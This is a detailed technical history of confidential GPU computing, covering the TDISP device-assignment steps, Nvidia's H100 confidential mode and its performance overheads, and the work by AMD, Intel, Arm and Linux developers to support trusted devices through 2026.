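Suppose a cloud provider has a GPU that it offers as a single interface, and a customer wants to run an AI model on it in a confidential virtual machine. The details vary by processor, but Intel's version goes roughly as follows:

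1. **Connect.** The hypervisor finds a bit in the GPU's capability register that indicates support for TDISP. It asks the TSM to open an SPDM session with the GPU and to set up encryption on the link.
2. **Configure.** The hypervisor chooses addresses for the GPU's registers. The interface is unlocked, so it can still change them.
3. **Lock.** At the hypervisor's request, the TSM agrees on a TDISP version with the GPU and sends the lock request. The GPU discards any unfinished traffic and freezes its settings.
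4. **Assign.** The hypervisor presents the GPU to the virtual machine, which sees a PCIe device but does not yet trust it.
5. **Verify.** The virtual machine checks the certificates and measurements, fetches the interface report, and compares it with the addresses it has received.
6. **Accept.** The virtual machine tells the TSM that it accepts the GPU, then accepts the mappings for its registers and for DMA.
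7. **Start.** The virtual machine tells the TSM that it wants to start the GPU and asks the hypervisor to send the request. The hypervisor has to go to the TSM for the encrypted message, and the TSM checks that it matches what the virtual machine asked for. On receiving it, the GPU enters the running state.
8. **Use.** The virtual machine places the model's weights in private memory, and the GPU reads them directly.
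9. **Remove.** The virtual machine tells the hypervisor that it has finished, and the TSM sends the stop request. The GPU erases the weights and returns to unlocked. The hypervisor then removes the mappings.

The session and the link encryption can stay in place for the next customer, whose virtual machine would begin at the second or third step. The hypervisor can also start the removal itself, in case the virtual machine has crashed. AMD designed its removal process to need no cooperation from the virtual machine and to free the host's resources even if someone has pulled the GPU out of the server.

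### What TDISP leaves to each processor maker

PCI-SIG standardized the connection between processor and device because the two often come from different companies. Neustadter and Solomon describe a data center whose software already works with company A's processor but must also work with devices from companies B and C. With one protocol, a virtual machine does not need a separate security scheme for every device. PCI-SIG did not standardize the processor's own protections, which already differed between makers.

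| Part | Set by TDISP | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Host's security manager | Its duties and its messages to the device | Where it runs, and the commands by which a hypervisor or virtual machine calls it |
| Access to private memory | When a device may send requests, and how it marks them | How the IOMMU checks them |
| Attestation | How a virtual machine obtains the evidence | Which devices and firmware it should accept |
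| Inside the device | That it must isolate customers and erase their data | How it does so |

AMD and Intel have very different ways of clearing stale address translations from an IOMMU. The IOMMU caches recent translations, and a stale entry could let a GPU reach memory after the customer has removed it. AMD gives the virtual machine a direct interface to the IOMMU, so the virtual machine can clear stale entries without going through the hypervisor. Intel has the TDX module track and clear them. An operating system that supports both has to handle two procedures for the same job.

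TDISP has optional features, including one that lets two GPUs exchange data over their own encrypted stream. Without it, their traffic can go through the processor, which decrypts and re-encrypts every packet. Intel's guide for device makers leaves out this feature, so a GPU could meet Intel's requirements without supporting it.

The approved standard was therefore enough for a GPU maker to start on a design, but not for someone writing an operating system. In its 2022 paper, Intel separated the software that any TDISP system would need from the software specific to TDX. The shared software includes the mailbox, SPDM, link encryption and the handling of the four states. The TDX software affects how the hypervisor manages memory, device registers and the IOMMU. The virtual machine's operating system also has to change. For example, it had always placed its DMA buffers in shared memory, but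 now has to put them in private memory for devices it has accepted.

The specific part had to wait until the processor makers published their interfaces. AMD described its design, SEV-TIO, in March 2023. Intel's *TDX Connect Architecture* (2023), published the same month, sets out the processor's side of TDISP on Intel machines. Some of the details took much longer. Intel's *TDX Guest Hypervisor Communication Interface 2.0 extension* (2026) covers the calls between a virtual machine and a hypervisor when they use TDX Connect. In February 2026, more than three and a half years after PCI-SIG finished TDISP, the extension was still at version 0.9.4, and Intel described it as a work in progress that could change.

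Linux developers had to support several of these designs at once. *PCI/TSM* names four processor technologies that TDISP could serve: Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP, Arm's CCA and RISC-V's CoVE. By 2025 their makers were solving the same problems differently in their own copies of the kernel, according to a developer's message published by LWN. The kernel's maintainers still had to reconcile the results.

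## Hopper: confidential computing without the new standards, 2018 to 2025

Nvidia sold a confidential GPU before any processor was ready to use TDISP. Its Hopper-generation H100 uses SPDM to agree on keys but does not use IDE or TDISP. Instead, it relies on Nvidia's own driver and hardware, and data reach the GPU through a bounce buffer. This design got confidential computing to customers sooner, but it slows traffic between the processor and the GPU.

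### Research designs and the A100 preview

Researchers had proposed protected GPUs several years earlier. In 2018 Volos, Vaswani and Bruno published Graviton, a design that changes the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives work from the host. In 2019 Jang and colleagues published HIX, which changes the connection between the CPU and the GPU. Gu and colleagues note that Volos and colleagues could only emulate their changes because Nvidia's GPUs are proprietary, and that HIX does not protect against physical attacks on the PCIe link or the GPU's memory. Other researchers relied on software alone. Honeycomb (2023), for example, analyzes GPU programs before they run. The most direct solution was to change the chip and its firmware, but only the manufacturer could do that.

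Nvidia's first attempt was based on a feature for protecting Hollywood films. Its GPUs could already set aside a region of memory for decrypted video. Any part of the chip except the display engine would fault if it read from this region and then tried to write outside it. Some of Nvidia's engineers wondered whether a similar region could hold a customer's data. They found that the A100, the H100's predecessor, had the hardware for a limited version. With new firmware, only one secure microcontroller could move data out of the region, and it encrypted the data first.

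This method, Ampere Protected Memory, kept a customer's data secret but not the code, and it could not stop an attacker from altering either. Microsoft opened a limited preview on Azure in spring 2022, according to *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by an Nvidia engineer and a Microsoft engineer. The preview used Azure's Trusted Launch virtual machines, which check the software that boots but do not use a processor TEE. It was still running in March 2023, and Microsoft told Nvidia what it learned about the limitations.

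### Why the H100 did not wait for TDISP

Nvidia's engineers asked for full confidential computing late in the H100's hardware development, and several teams had to work together to fit it in. The request must have come well before March 2022, when Nvidia announced the chip. PCI-SIG did not finish TDISP until July, so Nvidia had to settle the hardware design while the standard could still change.

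A GPU that supported TDISP would also have had no compatible processor. AMD and Intel described their designs for TDISP support in processors in March 2023, a year after Nvidia announced the H100. In its February 2024 release notes, Nvidia (2024) still listed as a limitation that processors of that generation did not let devices access a virtual machine's memory.

IDE was available earlier, but only as an optional amendment to PCIe 5.0, the version the H100 uses. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) notes that Nvidia instead combined SPDM with its own encryption of the data.

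| Job | On the direct path | On the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the GPU and agree on keys | SPDM | SPDM, between Nvidia's driver and the GPU |
| Encrypt data on the link | IDE, in the PCIe ports | AES-GCM, in the driver and the GPU's copy engines |
| Stop the host from changing settings | TDISP's locked state | Nvidia's firewalls, and a mode that only a reset can change |
| Give the GPU access to private memory | TDISP and checks in the IOMMU | No access; the GPU uses shared memory |

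Nvidia could build everything in the last column itself because it makes both the GPU and its driver. It still followed other public standards where they suited the job. For example, the expected values for attestation use a format from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body for hardware security.

### How the H100 starts up

Before a customer's program can run, the GPU has to enter confidential mode and prove that it has done so. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud and Gu and colleagues describe the sequence:

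1. **Select the mode.** The host writes a setting to a small memory chip attached to the GPU, then resets the GPU. Changing the mode again takes another reset.
2. **Erase and close.** The GPU's firmware erases its memory, its registers and any old keys. It sets up firewalls around the protected memory before it opens the PCIe link.
3. **Boot the firmware.** The GPU has several small security processors, which start in order. The first runs from permanent code that checks the signature on its firmware. It then checks the firmware of the next one, called the GSP, which manages the GPU. The GSP in turn checks a third, the SEC2, although Gu and colleagues had to infer how.
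4. **Open an SPDM session.** The driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the GSP agree on a master secret. They derive 44 keys from it, including 32 for the copy engines, the units that move data into and out of the GPU's memory.
5. **Attest.** Software in the virtual machine checks a chain of five certificates and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements in the GPU's signed report with the values that Nvidia publishes for that version of the firmware and driver.
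6. **Accept work.** The driver refuses to run GPU programs until the customer's software marks the GPU as ready.

The attestation report also shows which mode the GPU is in, so the customer can tell if the host chose the wrong one. This matters because the H100 has a third mode, for developers, which sends data through the same software but with the protections off.

The last step is marking the GPU as ready. Nvidia says that customers can do this themselves, and recommends attesting the GPU first. Customers also have to rely on Nvidia for nearly everything involved, including the chip, the driver, the expected measurements and the revocation service.

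### Encrypting data and commands

Once the GPU is ready, data can move through the bounce buffer. The driver encrypts and decrypts it in software at one end, and the GPU's copy engines do so in hardware at the other. As in IDE, counters at both ends stop the host from replaying old blocks.

Commands are harder to protect than data. Normally, the driver writes commands into memory shared by the processor and the GPU, then signals the GPU to fetch them. In confidential mode, the host can read and change any memory they share.

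Gu and colleagues worked out Nvidia's solution by modifying its open-source memory-management driver. At startup, the driver sends signed commands to the SEC2, which sets up 16 launch channels inside the GPU's protected memory. Later, the driver encrypts each batch of commands and leaves it in shared memory. Instructions already stored in a launch channel decrypt the batch into protected memory and start it. The GPU then encrypts the signal that the work is finished, and the driver decrypts it. Gu and colleagues suspect that the closed-source driver for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running programs on its GPUs, works in a similar way. These extra steps help explain why starting work on the GPU takes much longer in confidential mode.

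The host can still learn a few things. Gu and colleagues read the GPU's whole 16 MB register window from the host and found that 99.78% of the locations returned zero. Another 1,042 returned some other value, and Nvidia has not documented most of its registers. They also found that the driver encrypts the content of its messages to the GSP but not the headers, so the host could often guess what type of command the driver was sending. They reported these findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the headers too.

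### From announcement to cloud service

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| March 22, 2022 | Nvidia announces the H100 |
| Late 2022 | The H100 reaches the market, without software for its confidential mode |
| July 2023 | Nvidia opens early access to the software |
| November 2023 | Microsoft opens a preview on Azure |
| February to April 2024 | Nvidia makes the software generally available |
| September 24, 2024 | Microsoft makes the Azure service generally available |
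| October 2024 | Google's service is in preview |
| April 2025 | Nvidia makes Protected PCIe, a mode for eight GPUs, generally available |
| By September 2025 | Google's service is in production |

According to Nvidia, early access came with an update to CUDA 12.2. The accompanying white paper, Nertney's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (2023), is dated July 25. Nvidia spent the next several months working on performance and hardening the driver, a delay that had little to do with standards or other companies.

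General availability could be dated to February, March or April 2024, giving a lead time of 23, 24 or 25 months from the H100's announcement. The release notes are dated February, but they require driver 550.54.15, which Nvidia's *Version 550.54.15(Linux)/551.78(Windows)* (2024) dates to March 18. Nvidia's *Confidential Compute* page dates the public announcement to April 25. March is probably the best choice, because that is when customers could install the supported driver.

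The 2024 release supported only one whole GPU per virtual machine. In March 2023, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud had also described virtual machines with several GPUs, and single GPUs divided among several customers using confidential computing. Nvidia warned that the software could not replace its encryption keys while running, so a customer who had encrypted too much data with one set of keys had to restart the virtual machine to get new ones.

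Even this method needed changes to operating systems. Microsoft had to modify its Hyper-V hypervisor and Linux's PCIe driver so that a confidential virtual machine could find and configure a GPU. In its April 2024 announcement, Nvidia listed Ubuntu kernels with vendors' patches for AMD and Intel machines, and said mainline Linux 6.9 should support both the host and the guest.

Microsoft's finished service used AMD processors and started in two regions, one in the eastern United States and one in western Europe. Hande recommended it for small and medium-sized models.

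Google took longer. *How Confidential Accelerators can boost AI workload security* (Young and Lugani, 2024) described a planned service in June 2024, which was in preview as of October, according to an editor's note. By September 2025, Azure and Google Cloud were the only clouds offering confidential H100s in production, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Google had announced its service with the eight-GPU Protected PCIe mode, but the machine type it requires for confidential H100s has only one GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026).

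### Eight GPUs, with NVLink unencrypted

The largest AI models do not fit in one GPU's memory, so companies spread them over several GPUs joined by NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. Nvidia originally planned to encrypt this traffic. In the scheme Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud presented, one GPU's copy engine would encrypt the data and send it to a bounce buffer in the other GPU's unprotected memory, where a second copy engine would fetch and decrypt it.

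Protected PCIe, released in April 2025, instead assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one confidential virtual machine. Attestation covers the GPUs and the switches, and traffic between the GPUs and the processor remains encrypted. But Nvidia removed NVLink encryption to improve performance, so anyone who can tap the links or switches inside the server could read or alter the data that the GPUs exchange. Customers have to decide whether they trust the operator's physical security enough to accept this risk.

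*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests why Nvidia gave up the encryption. Lee, Wang and colleagues emulated encrypted traffic between GPUs that were training a model together. After processing their own shares of the data, the GPUs add up their results by passing pieces around a ring. With N GPUs this takes 2(N − 1) steps, each of which requires encryption and decryption. On four GPUs, each round of training took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2.

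Sending fewer, larger messages greatly reduced the slowdown, but training on four GPUs still took about three times as long as without encryption. The encryption was emulated, so these figures are not measurements of any product. Overhead can be much lower with dedicated hardware. In one set of tests on Nvidia's later Blackwell GPUs, which encrypt NVLink, it was 10% to 13% for training on eight GPUs.

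Protected PCIe arrived 28 to 30 months after the H100 reached the market, even though the feature avoided IDE and TDISP and used GPUs and switches from a single company.

### How much the bounce buffer slows transfers

*Towards GPU Passthrough in Intel TDX* (Sato, Uranami and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a bounce buffer's extra copy alone slows data transfer, using a small workstation GPU and no encryption. The copy reduced the GPU's normal transfer rate of 25.8 GB a second by 25% to 50%.

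Encryption has a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues tested an H100 with an Intel server processor, using blocks from 64 bytes to 1 GB. Transfers in confidential mode peaked at 3.03 GB a second and, in the worst case, took 19.7 times as long as in normal mode. The processor could encrypt only 3.36 GB a second, which explains most of the limit. The researchers fixed the processor at its base speed to get stable results, so a production server might be somewhat faster.

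Newer processors have raised the limit. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran each test with confidential mode on and off on the same server, using the Blackwell B200 GPU and a recent Intel processor. In confidential mode, with the bounce-buffer method, large transfers reached about 10 GB a second. Adding processor threads did not help, because the software uses only about one core at a time to encrypt data for each GPU. With 16 threads, the rate for sending data to the GPU fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB a second. Another comparison in the study measured only 3.5 GB a second with confidential mode and 51.6 without it, so the rate can vary a lot even on one machine.

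The difference is most noticeable when a server loads a model. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, take up about 16 GB. At the two rates in the last comparison, sending them over the link would take 0.3 seconds without confidential mode and 4.6 seconds with it. Few customers would mind the delay if the server loads the model once and uses it all day.

Confidential mode slows a server much more when it keeps switching between models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, ran three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on one H100, with only one loaded at a time. In 20-minute runs, the GPU handled 45% to 70% more requests without confidential mode, so turning the mode on reduced throughput by 31% to 41%. When each request had to finish within 40 seconds, 50% did so with the mode on and 70% with it off. With a limit of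 80 seconds, more than 90% finished in time in both cases.

### Why small transfers suffer most

Asad and Grunseid also measured how the transfer rate depends on the size of the block. Dividing the size by the rate gives the approximate time for each transfer:

| Size of transfer | Rate in confidential mode | Time per transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | 32 microseconds |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | 35 microseconds |
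| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s | 53 microseconds |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | 145 microseconds |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | 7,000 microseconds |

A 64 KB transfer contains 16 times as much data as a 4 KB one but takes only about a tenth longer. The times roughly fit a simple formula:

time ≈ 30 microseconds + size ÷ 10 GB/s

For a 4 KB transfer, the second term is 0.4 microseconds, so almost all of the time is fixed. For 64 MB, the second term is about 6,700 microseconds, and the fixed time hardly matters. Encryption takes only 3 to 6 microseconds of the fixed time, and the rest goes to other work, some of which an ordinary transfer would also need.

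AI software makes many small exchanges with the GPU. In confidential mode, the driver has to send an encrypted command each time the software starts a kernel, a program that runs on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that this took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. Yang and colleagues found that starting a kernel on the H100 took up to 5.31 times as long in confidential mode.

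The worst results came from unified virtual memory, which moves data to the GPU only when a program tries to use it. In confidential mode the system has to encrypt this data page by page as the program requests it, and one of Yang and colleagues' test kernels took more than 160,000 times as long to run. Programs that copied their data to the GPU beforehand ran their kernels at almost normal speed. The slowdown is a problem for some existing software that uses pinned memory, which confidential mode does not support, because Nvidia's release notes offered unified virtual memory as the substitute.

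### Why large models often lose little

A language model's weights stay in the GPU's memory after loading. To produce each new token (a word or part of a word), the GPU does a huge amount of arithmetic on data it already holds, and confidential mode does not slow that arithmetic down. Only commands and a few bytes of text cross the link.

The loss therefore depends on how the fixed cost of the commands compares with the length of each step. Suppose that a step normally takes a time T and needs n commands, each of which takes c longer in confidential mode. The fraction of throughput lost is then:

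loss = nc ÷ (T + nc)

Asad and Grunseid tested this idea with a 9-billion-parameter model on vLLM, a popular program for running language models. With eight requests at a time, a step normally took 4.51 milliseconds. Each step needed about 185 commands, and each command took an extra 12 microseconds, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to the step. The formula predicts a loss of about a third, which matches the measured drop from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. If the step had normally taken 20 milliseconds, the same commands would have lowered the rate by only 10%.

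Steps take longer with larger models and larger batches of requests. This explains why Hande reported negligible losses for most models on Azure but higher losses for small ones, and recommended larger batches or longer inputs to reduce them. It also fits an early benchmark by Zhu, Yin and colleagues, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). According to the blog post *GPU Confidential Computing*, losses in that benchmark were below 7% for most requests and close to zero for the largest models.

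More recent tests on a commercial cloud service were less favorable. Wang and colleagues rented an H100 from Google and ran two models with confidential mode on and off:

| | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 10 | 5 |
| Increase in time to the first token | 21.8% | 27.8% |
| Tokens per second, ordinary mode | 1,459 | 994 |
| Tokens per second, confidential mode | 1,239 | 820 |
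| Throughput lost | 15% | 17% |

Wang and colleagues give the throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% of throughput in confidential mode. The last row gives them as percentages of ordinary throughput, which shows how much a customer loses by turning the mode on. Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15% to 25% extra capacity.

The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, lost more in this test, which seems to contradict the rule. Its steps may be short for its size, because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Wang and colleagues did not measure where the time went, and they caution that batching, scheduling and other settings could also have affected the result.

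Much of the performance loss comes from software that wasn't designed for confidential mode. One remedy is a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of kernels so that the CPU can start them with a single command. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid with 181 kernels per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the CPU started the kernels one by one, but 1.04 times as long with a graph.

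Another remedy changes how the processor reads back each new token. SGLang, another program for running language models, normally does this while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode the copy blocks everything else, so the GPU sits idle until it finishes. An 8-billion-parameter model lost 34% to 39% of its throughput as a result. Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate thread and made some related changes. With these, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% in most tests and 6.5% in the worst one. The larger model would probably have lost less anyway, but the time per token on a single GPU also fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without confidential mode.

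Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, found a similar range on Blackwell GPUs. The delay between tokens rose by about 1% with software adapted to confidential mode and by about 30% with ordinary software under heavy load. With few simultaneous requests, it more than doubled.

In June 2026, more than two years after Nvidia declared the H100's confidential mode ready for production, the leading programs for running language models still did not include the separate-thread change as standard. Customers who installed these programs unmodified could lose a third or more of their throughput.

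## Support for trusted devices in processors and Linux, 2023 to 2026

The H100 could work with existing processors because a bounce buffer needs only shared memory, but the direct path required new processors and operating system support for them. AMD and Intel published their designs in March 2023 and had suitable chips on sale by early 2025. The official Linux kernel did not gain the first of four planned phases of support until February 2026, and then only for AMD processors. In the test versions of Linux 7.2 that summer, a confidential virtual machine still could not accept a device.

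### What the host has to add

A processor that already runs confidential virtual machines needs four more things to support TEE-IO. The PCIe root port, where a device's link enters the processor, must encrypt and decrypt IDE traffic. The IOMMU needs a record of the devices a customer has accepted, in tables the host cannot alter. The virtual machine needs a protected route to the device's registers. A security manager must set all of this up in place of the untrusted hypervisor.

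AMD's white paper explains how these parts work together in SEV-TIO. Suppose a GPU asks to read a page of a customer's private memory:

1. The root port checks and decrypts the request. The request carries a requester ID, which identifies the GPU on the PCIe bus, and the IDE check stops another device from using the GPU's ID.
2. The IOMMU uses the ID to find the GPU's entry in the Secure Device Table. The entry gives the virtual machine that the GPU belongs to, and the GPU's privilege level inside that virtual machine.
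3. The IOMMU translates the address in the request into a physical address. The virtual machine's own tables can supply the first part of the translation, and the host's tables supply the second.
4. The IOMMU looks up the physical page in the page-ownership table. It applies the same check that the processor would apply to the virtual machine itself, and rejects the request if the page belongs to someone else.

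Only AMD's Secure Processor can write to the Secure Device Table. The host keeps its ordinary device table and still decides where each page sits in physical memory. It could therefore point the GPU at another customer's page, but the access would fail the last check.

The virtual machine also needs access to the GPU's registers, which it uses to send the GPU commands. SEV-TIO maps these registers into the virtual machine as private memory, so the processor checks the ownership table before passing a write to the GPU. Entries in that table have a Validated bit, which a virtual machine sets when it starts using a page. If the hypervisor later changes the page's entry, the bit clears and the virtual machine's next access causes an exception. The instruction that virtual machines use to set this bit for ordinary memory does not work on device registers. With SEV-TIO, the virtual machine instead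 checks that the pages lead to the right GPU, then has the Secure Processor set the bit.

The virtual machine also uses registers to access the IOMMU directly and clear old address translations. A hypervisor could present a false IOMMU, so the virtual machine has to bind the IOMMU to itself with a procedure much like the one for the GPU.

### Where each company puts the security manager

The three main designs differ most in where the security manager runs. AMD's runs on the Secure Processor, while Intel's TDX module and the Realm Management Monitor in Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) run on the main processor in a protected mode. Dan Williams, the Intel engineer who maintains the Linux code for security managers, calls them "quasi-hypervisor software" in *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*, his summary of the code for Linux 6.19.

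| Part | Intel TDX Connect | AMD SEV-TIO | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security manager | TDX module, on the main processor | Firmware on the Secure Processor | Realm Management Monitor, on the main processor |
| Link encryption | In the root port; the TDX module arranges the keys | In the PCIe controller; the firmware arranges the keys | In the root port; the monitor arranges the keys |
| Device access to private memory | Translation tables that the TDX module controls | Secure Device Table and page-ownership check | Translation tables that the monitor controls |
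| Device registers | Private mappings that the TDX module controls | Private memory that the firmware marks as validated | Private mappings that the virtual machine checks against the device's report |

The location of the security manager affected how much work Linux needed. AMD's Secure Processor appears to the kernel as a PCI device with a mailbox, and Linux already had a driver for it. Intel has no such device, so its engineers created a virtual one called tdx_host to represent the security manager in the kernel and match the other designs (Gao, 2026, *coco/tdx-host*).

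The kernel must also switch on the processor's virtualization mode before the TDX module can run, and KVM, the Linux hypervisor, used to do this. An administrator might have had to load KVM, and keep it loaded, just to encrypt a PCIe link. Kernel developers moved this step out of KVM in early 2026, and the thread *Have TDX handle VMXON during bringup* includes a request for a stable copy of that change as a base for the first TDX Connect patches.

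Intel seems to have changed its design after publishing it. In the 2023 architecture, a helper virtual machine handled the SPDM session with the device. Intel's Linux patches of March 2026, part of the *PCI/TSM* work, instead rely on new extensions to the TDX module. These let the module run long operations that hardware interrupts can suspend, which an SPDM exchange with a slow device requires.

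According to Intel's *TDX Connect Architecture* (2023), the first generation of TDX Connect covers separate PCIe devices but not accelerators built into the processor package, and only some of the processor's I/O units support it. Intel also left out CXL and the advanced features of PCIe and of its own IOMMU.

### When the processors arrived

AMD launched its EPYC 9005 processors, which support SEV-TIO, in October 2024, 19 months after its white paper. AMD also lists them among the products that the IDE flaws of 2025 might affect, which confirms that the processors contain link encryption.

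Intel began selling Xeon 6 processors with performance cores in September 2024 and added more models in February 2025. In 2025 it also announced hardware support for TDX Connect on "many" Xeon 6 processors, in *Announcing Intel TDX Connect Support on Intel Xeon 6*, a post by an employee, AnandP. Customers also needed a host operating system and devices that supported the feature, and AnandP wrote that these would probably be ready later in 2025. AnandP added that Microsoft had committed to using the feature but was still in early development.

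That forecast was too optimistic. In December 2025, Intel advised customers concerned about the IDE flaws to install the first production release of TDX Connect once it became available.

Arm designs processors that other companies build, so its architecture has no single launch date. The interface between its monitor and the host was also less settled than Intel's or AMD's. In April 2026, Linux support for accepting devices on Arm was still based on a beta of version 2.0 of the monitor's specification.

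| | Design published | First chips on sale | Declared hardware support | Link encryption in mainline Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX Connect | March 2023 | September 2024 | 2025, on many Xeon 6 processors | Not in 7.2 |
| AMD SEV-TIO | March 2023 | October 2024 | EPYC 9005 | 6.19, February 2026 |
| Arm CCA | Monitor specification 2.0 in beta, April 2026 | Depends on the chipmaker | Depends on the chipmaker | Not in 6.19 |

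In October 2026 Intel announced a plan to phase out SGX, its older confidential-computing technology, after the Diamond Rapids generation of Xeon processors. Intel will concentrate on TDX and add trusted I/O and quantum-resistant cryptography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (2026). SGX protects a single application, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine. AnandP had described SGX as popular with security-focused customers because they have to trust so little code. Customers who move to TDX will have to trust an entire guest operating system, but will be able to connect a GPU.

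### How the Linux work began

Linux can run on both sides of the direct path, as the host operating system and as the guest operating system inside the confidential virtual machine, and both need changes. A developer proposes a change by posting a numbered series of patches to a public mailing list. Engineers from other companies comment on each version, and the developer posts revisions until the maintainers of the affected code agree. Linus Torvalds then merges the result into the next release. Releases come out every two to three months.

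Proposals for a common way to use the different security managers date back to at least April 2024. In August 2024 Alexey Kardashevskiy of AMD posted a 21-patch prototype of SEV-TIO covering both host and guest. He expected link encryption to start working after the first eight patches. The other 13 dealt with what happens after the link is encrypted. Six of them changed KVM, five changed the guest, and the last two were helpers for accessing encrypted registers.

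Williams posted the first version of a common layer in December 2024. He based its link-encryption steps on AMD's prototype and on Intel's unfinished code. The layer, called PCI/TSM after the host's security manager, contains the parts that every vendor needs, so each vendor writes a smaller driver for its own security manager.

Williams also wrote an emulated device and an emulated security manager, which let developers test the common code without any company's hardware and debate it without favoring one company's design. If the emulated version used a piece of common code, he required that a real vendor's driver also use it within one or two kernel releases.

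On March 3, 2025, in the second version of *PCI/TSM*, Williams predicted that mainline Linux would need "several more cycles" before it had a complete solution for even one vendor. He proposed a shared test kernel in the meantime, where the companies could combine code not yet ready for mainline.

### What the vendors had to agree on

Much of the negotiation concerned small details of the hardware, such as how to number encrypted streams. The first version of the common layer tied each stream's number to the slots it occupied in the device, the root port and the processor. Aneesh Kumar K.V, who works on Arm's support, pointed out that some security managers do not let the operating system choose the number, so Williams separated the number from the three slots. He also concluded that a number had to be unique only between one device and one root port. By October, Kardashevskiy had found a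 problem with that too, and wrote a patch that gives an ID to every stream on a device.

The companies also had to decide how much the common layer should do. Its first version included code to set up the root port. After comments from Kardashevskiy, Jonathan Cameron of Huawei and Bjorn Helgaas, who maintains Linux's PCI code, Williams moved this setup into each vendor's driver.

In March 2025 Williams removed the code for the port registers that record which memory addresses belong to an encrypted stream, because Kardashevskiy and Xu Yilun of Intel had questioned its value. By October the developers needed part of that code again, for traffic going to a device's registers, and Xu wrote the patch that restored it.

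A broader question was whether Linux needed the security managers for link encryption, since other developers were already working on code that would let the kernel authenticate PCIe devices by itself. Williams gives two reasons to use them. First, a confidential virtual machine will later need the security manager to confirm that the device can be trusted, and the security manager can do this only if it set the encryption keys. The host kernel cannot set them because the customer does not trust it. Second, only one of the processor architectures has a published way for an operating system to set keys in the root port. That one is probably Intel's, which has had a programming guide for this since June 2022.

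The kernel can still authenticate devices itself where there is no security manager. Both methods report their result through the same file, so an administrator's tools can check just that file.

The developers also agreed on how the guest would send requests through the host, such as a request for a device's interface report or a request to start the device. The host kernel passes these messages to the security manager without interpreting them, because the kernel is not trusted. This channel could also carry commands unrelated to security, so the common layer defines what vendors may use it for and blocks everything else by default.

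### The four phases

In November 2025, Kardashevskiy's patches for AMD processors, also under the *PCI/TSM* heading, listed four phases that he attributed to collaboration with Intel, Arm and the RISC-V developers:

1. **Link encryption.** The host opens a session with the device and encrypts the link. The guest is not involved.
2. **Lock and accept.** The host has the device lock its settings. The guest reads the interface report and accepts the device.
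3. **Private memory access.** The host connects the accepted device to the guest's private memory, and the guest to the device's private registers.
4. **Attestation.** The guest receives the device's certificates and measurements in a standard form.

The order of the phases reflects what was easiest to merge. Careful customers want to see a GPU's certificates and measurements before accepting it, so the second and third phases have limited practical use without the fourth or a vendor's substitute.

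Williams wanted steps that were small enough for reviewers to handle and useful on their own. Link encryption met both conditions because it mainly affects the PCI code and the vendors' own drivers, and it has value even without a confidential virtual machine. It authenticates the device and may stop someone with a probe from reading the traffic.

The second phase is harder because it changes a basic kernel assumption. Linux normally trusts any device that someone plugs in, but a confidential virtual machine must not trust a device before accepting it. The patch *device core: Introduce confidential device acceptance* notes that earlier proposals in this area did not move forward, and that new code at this level needs close scrutiny. It describes acceptance as "a violent operation" because it breaks the device's existing connections to memory and registers. The kernel therefore has to coordinate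 acceptance with the loading of the device's driver. Under the interface proposed in *Add Device Security (TVM Guest) operations support*, a guest cannot accept a device while a driver is using it.

For the third phase, several parts of the host kernel have to change together. KVM runs the virtual machine, VFIO assigns devices to it, and IOMMUFD controls the IOMMU. In May 2025, Xu posted *Host side (KVM/VFIO/IOMMUFD) support for TDISP using TSM*, a series of 30 patches to show the whole process. The first 11 dealt only with giving the guest access to the device's private registers. Xu requested comments on the series, partly to find where the vendors' needs differed.

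Intel had a further delay because mainline Linux could not host TDX virtual machines until the end of May 2025, when Torvalds merged more than 100 commits with about 6,000 lines of code, according to Bonzini's summary in *History log of /linux/arch/x86/kvm/vmx/tdx.h* (2025). TDX Connect extends TDX, so mainline could not have had a complete version of it before then.

### The merge in Linux 6.19

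The common layer had reached its seventh version by October 23, 2025. In *PCI/TSM*, Williams declared the connection procedure settled, "at the risk of tempting fate", and aimed for Linux 6.19. At least one vendor's driver still had to be ready in time, or the common layer might have to wait for the next release. An eighth version followed on October 31, and Williams added its main patch to his own tree on November 4.

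AMD supplied the driver. Kardashevskiy posted it on November 11 and a revised version, again as *PCI/TSM*, on November 21. Intel posted *PCI/TSM: TDX Connect*, a series of 26 patches, on November 17, but it did not go into Linux 6.19. Williams reported that the vendors had three implementations by then and that he had included only AMD's. He expected the others to follow in the next release, once some other dependencies were resolved.

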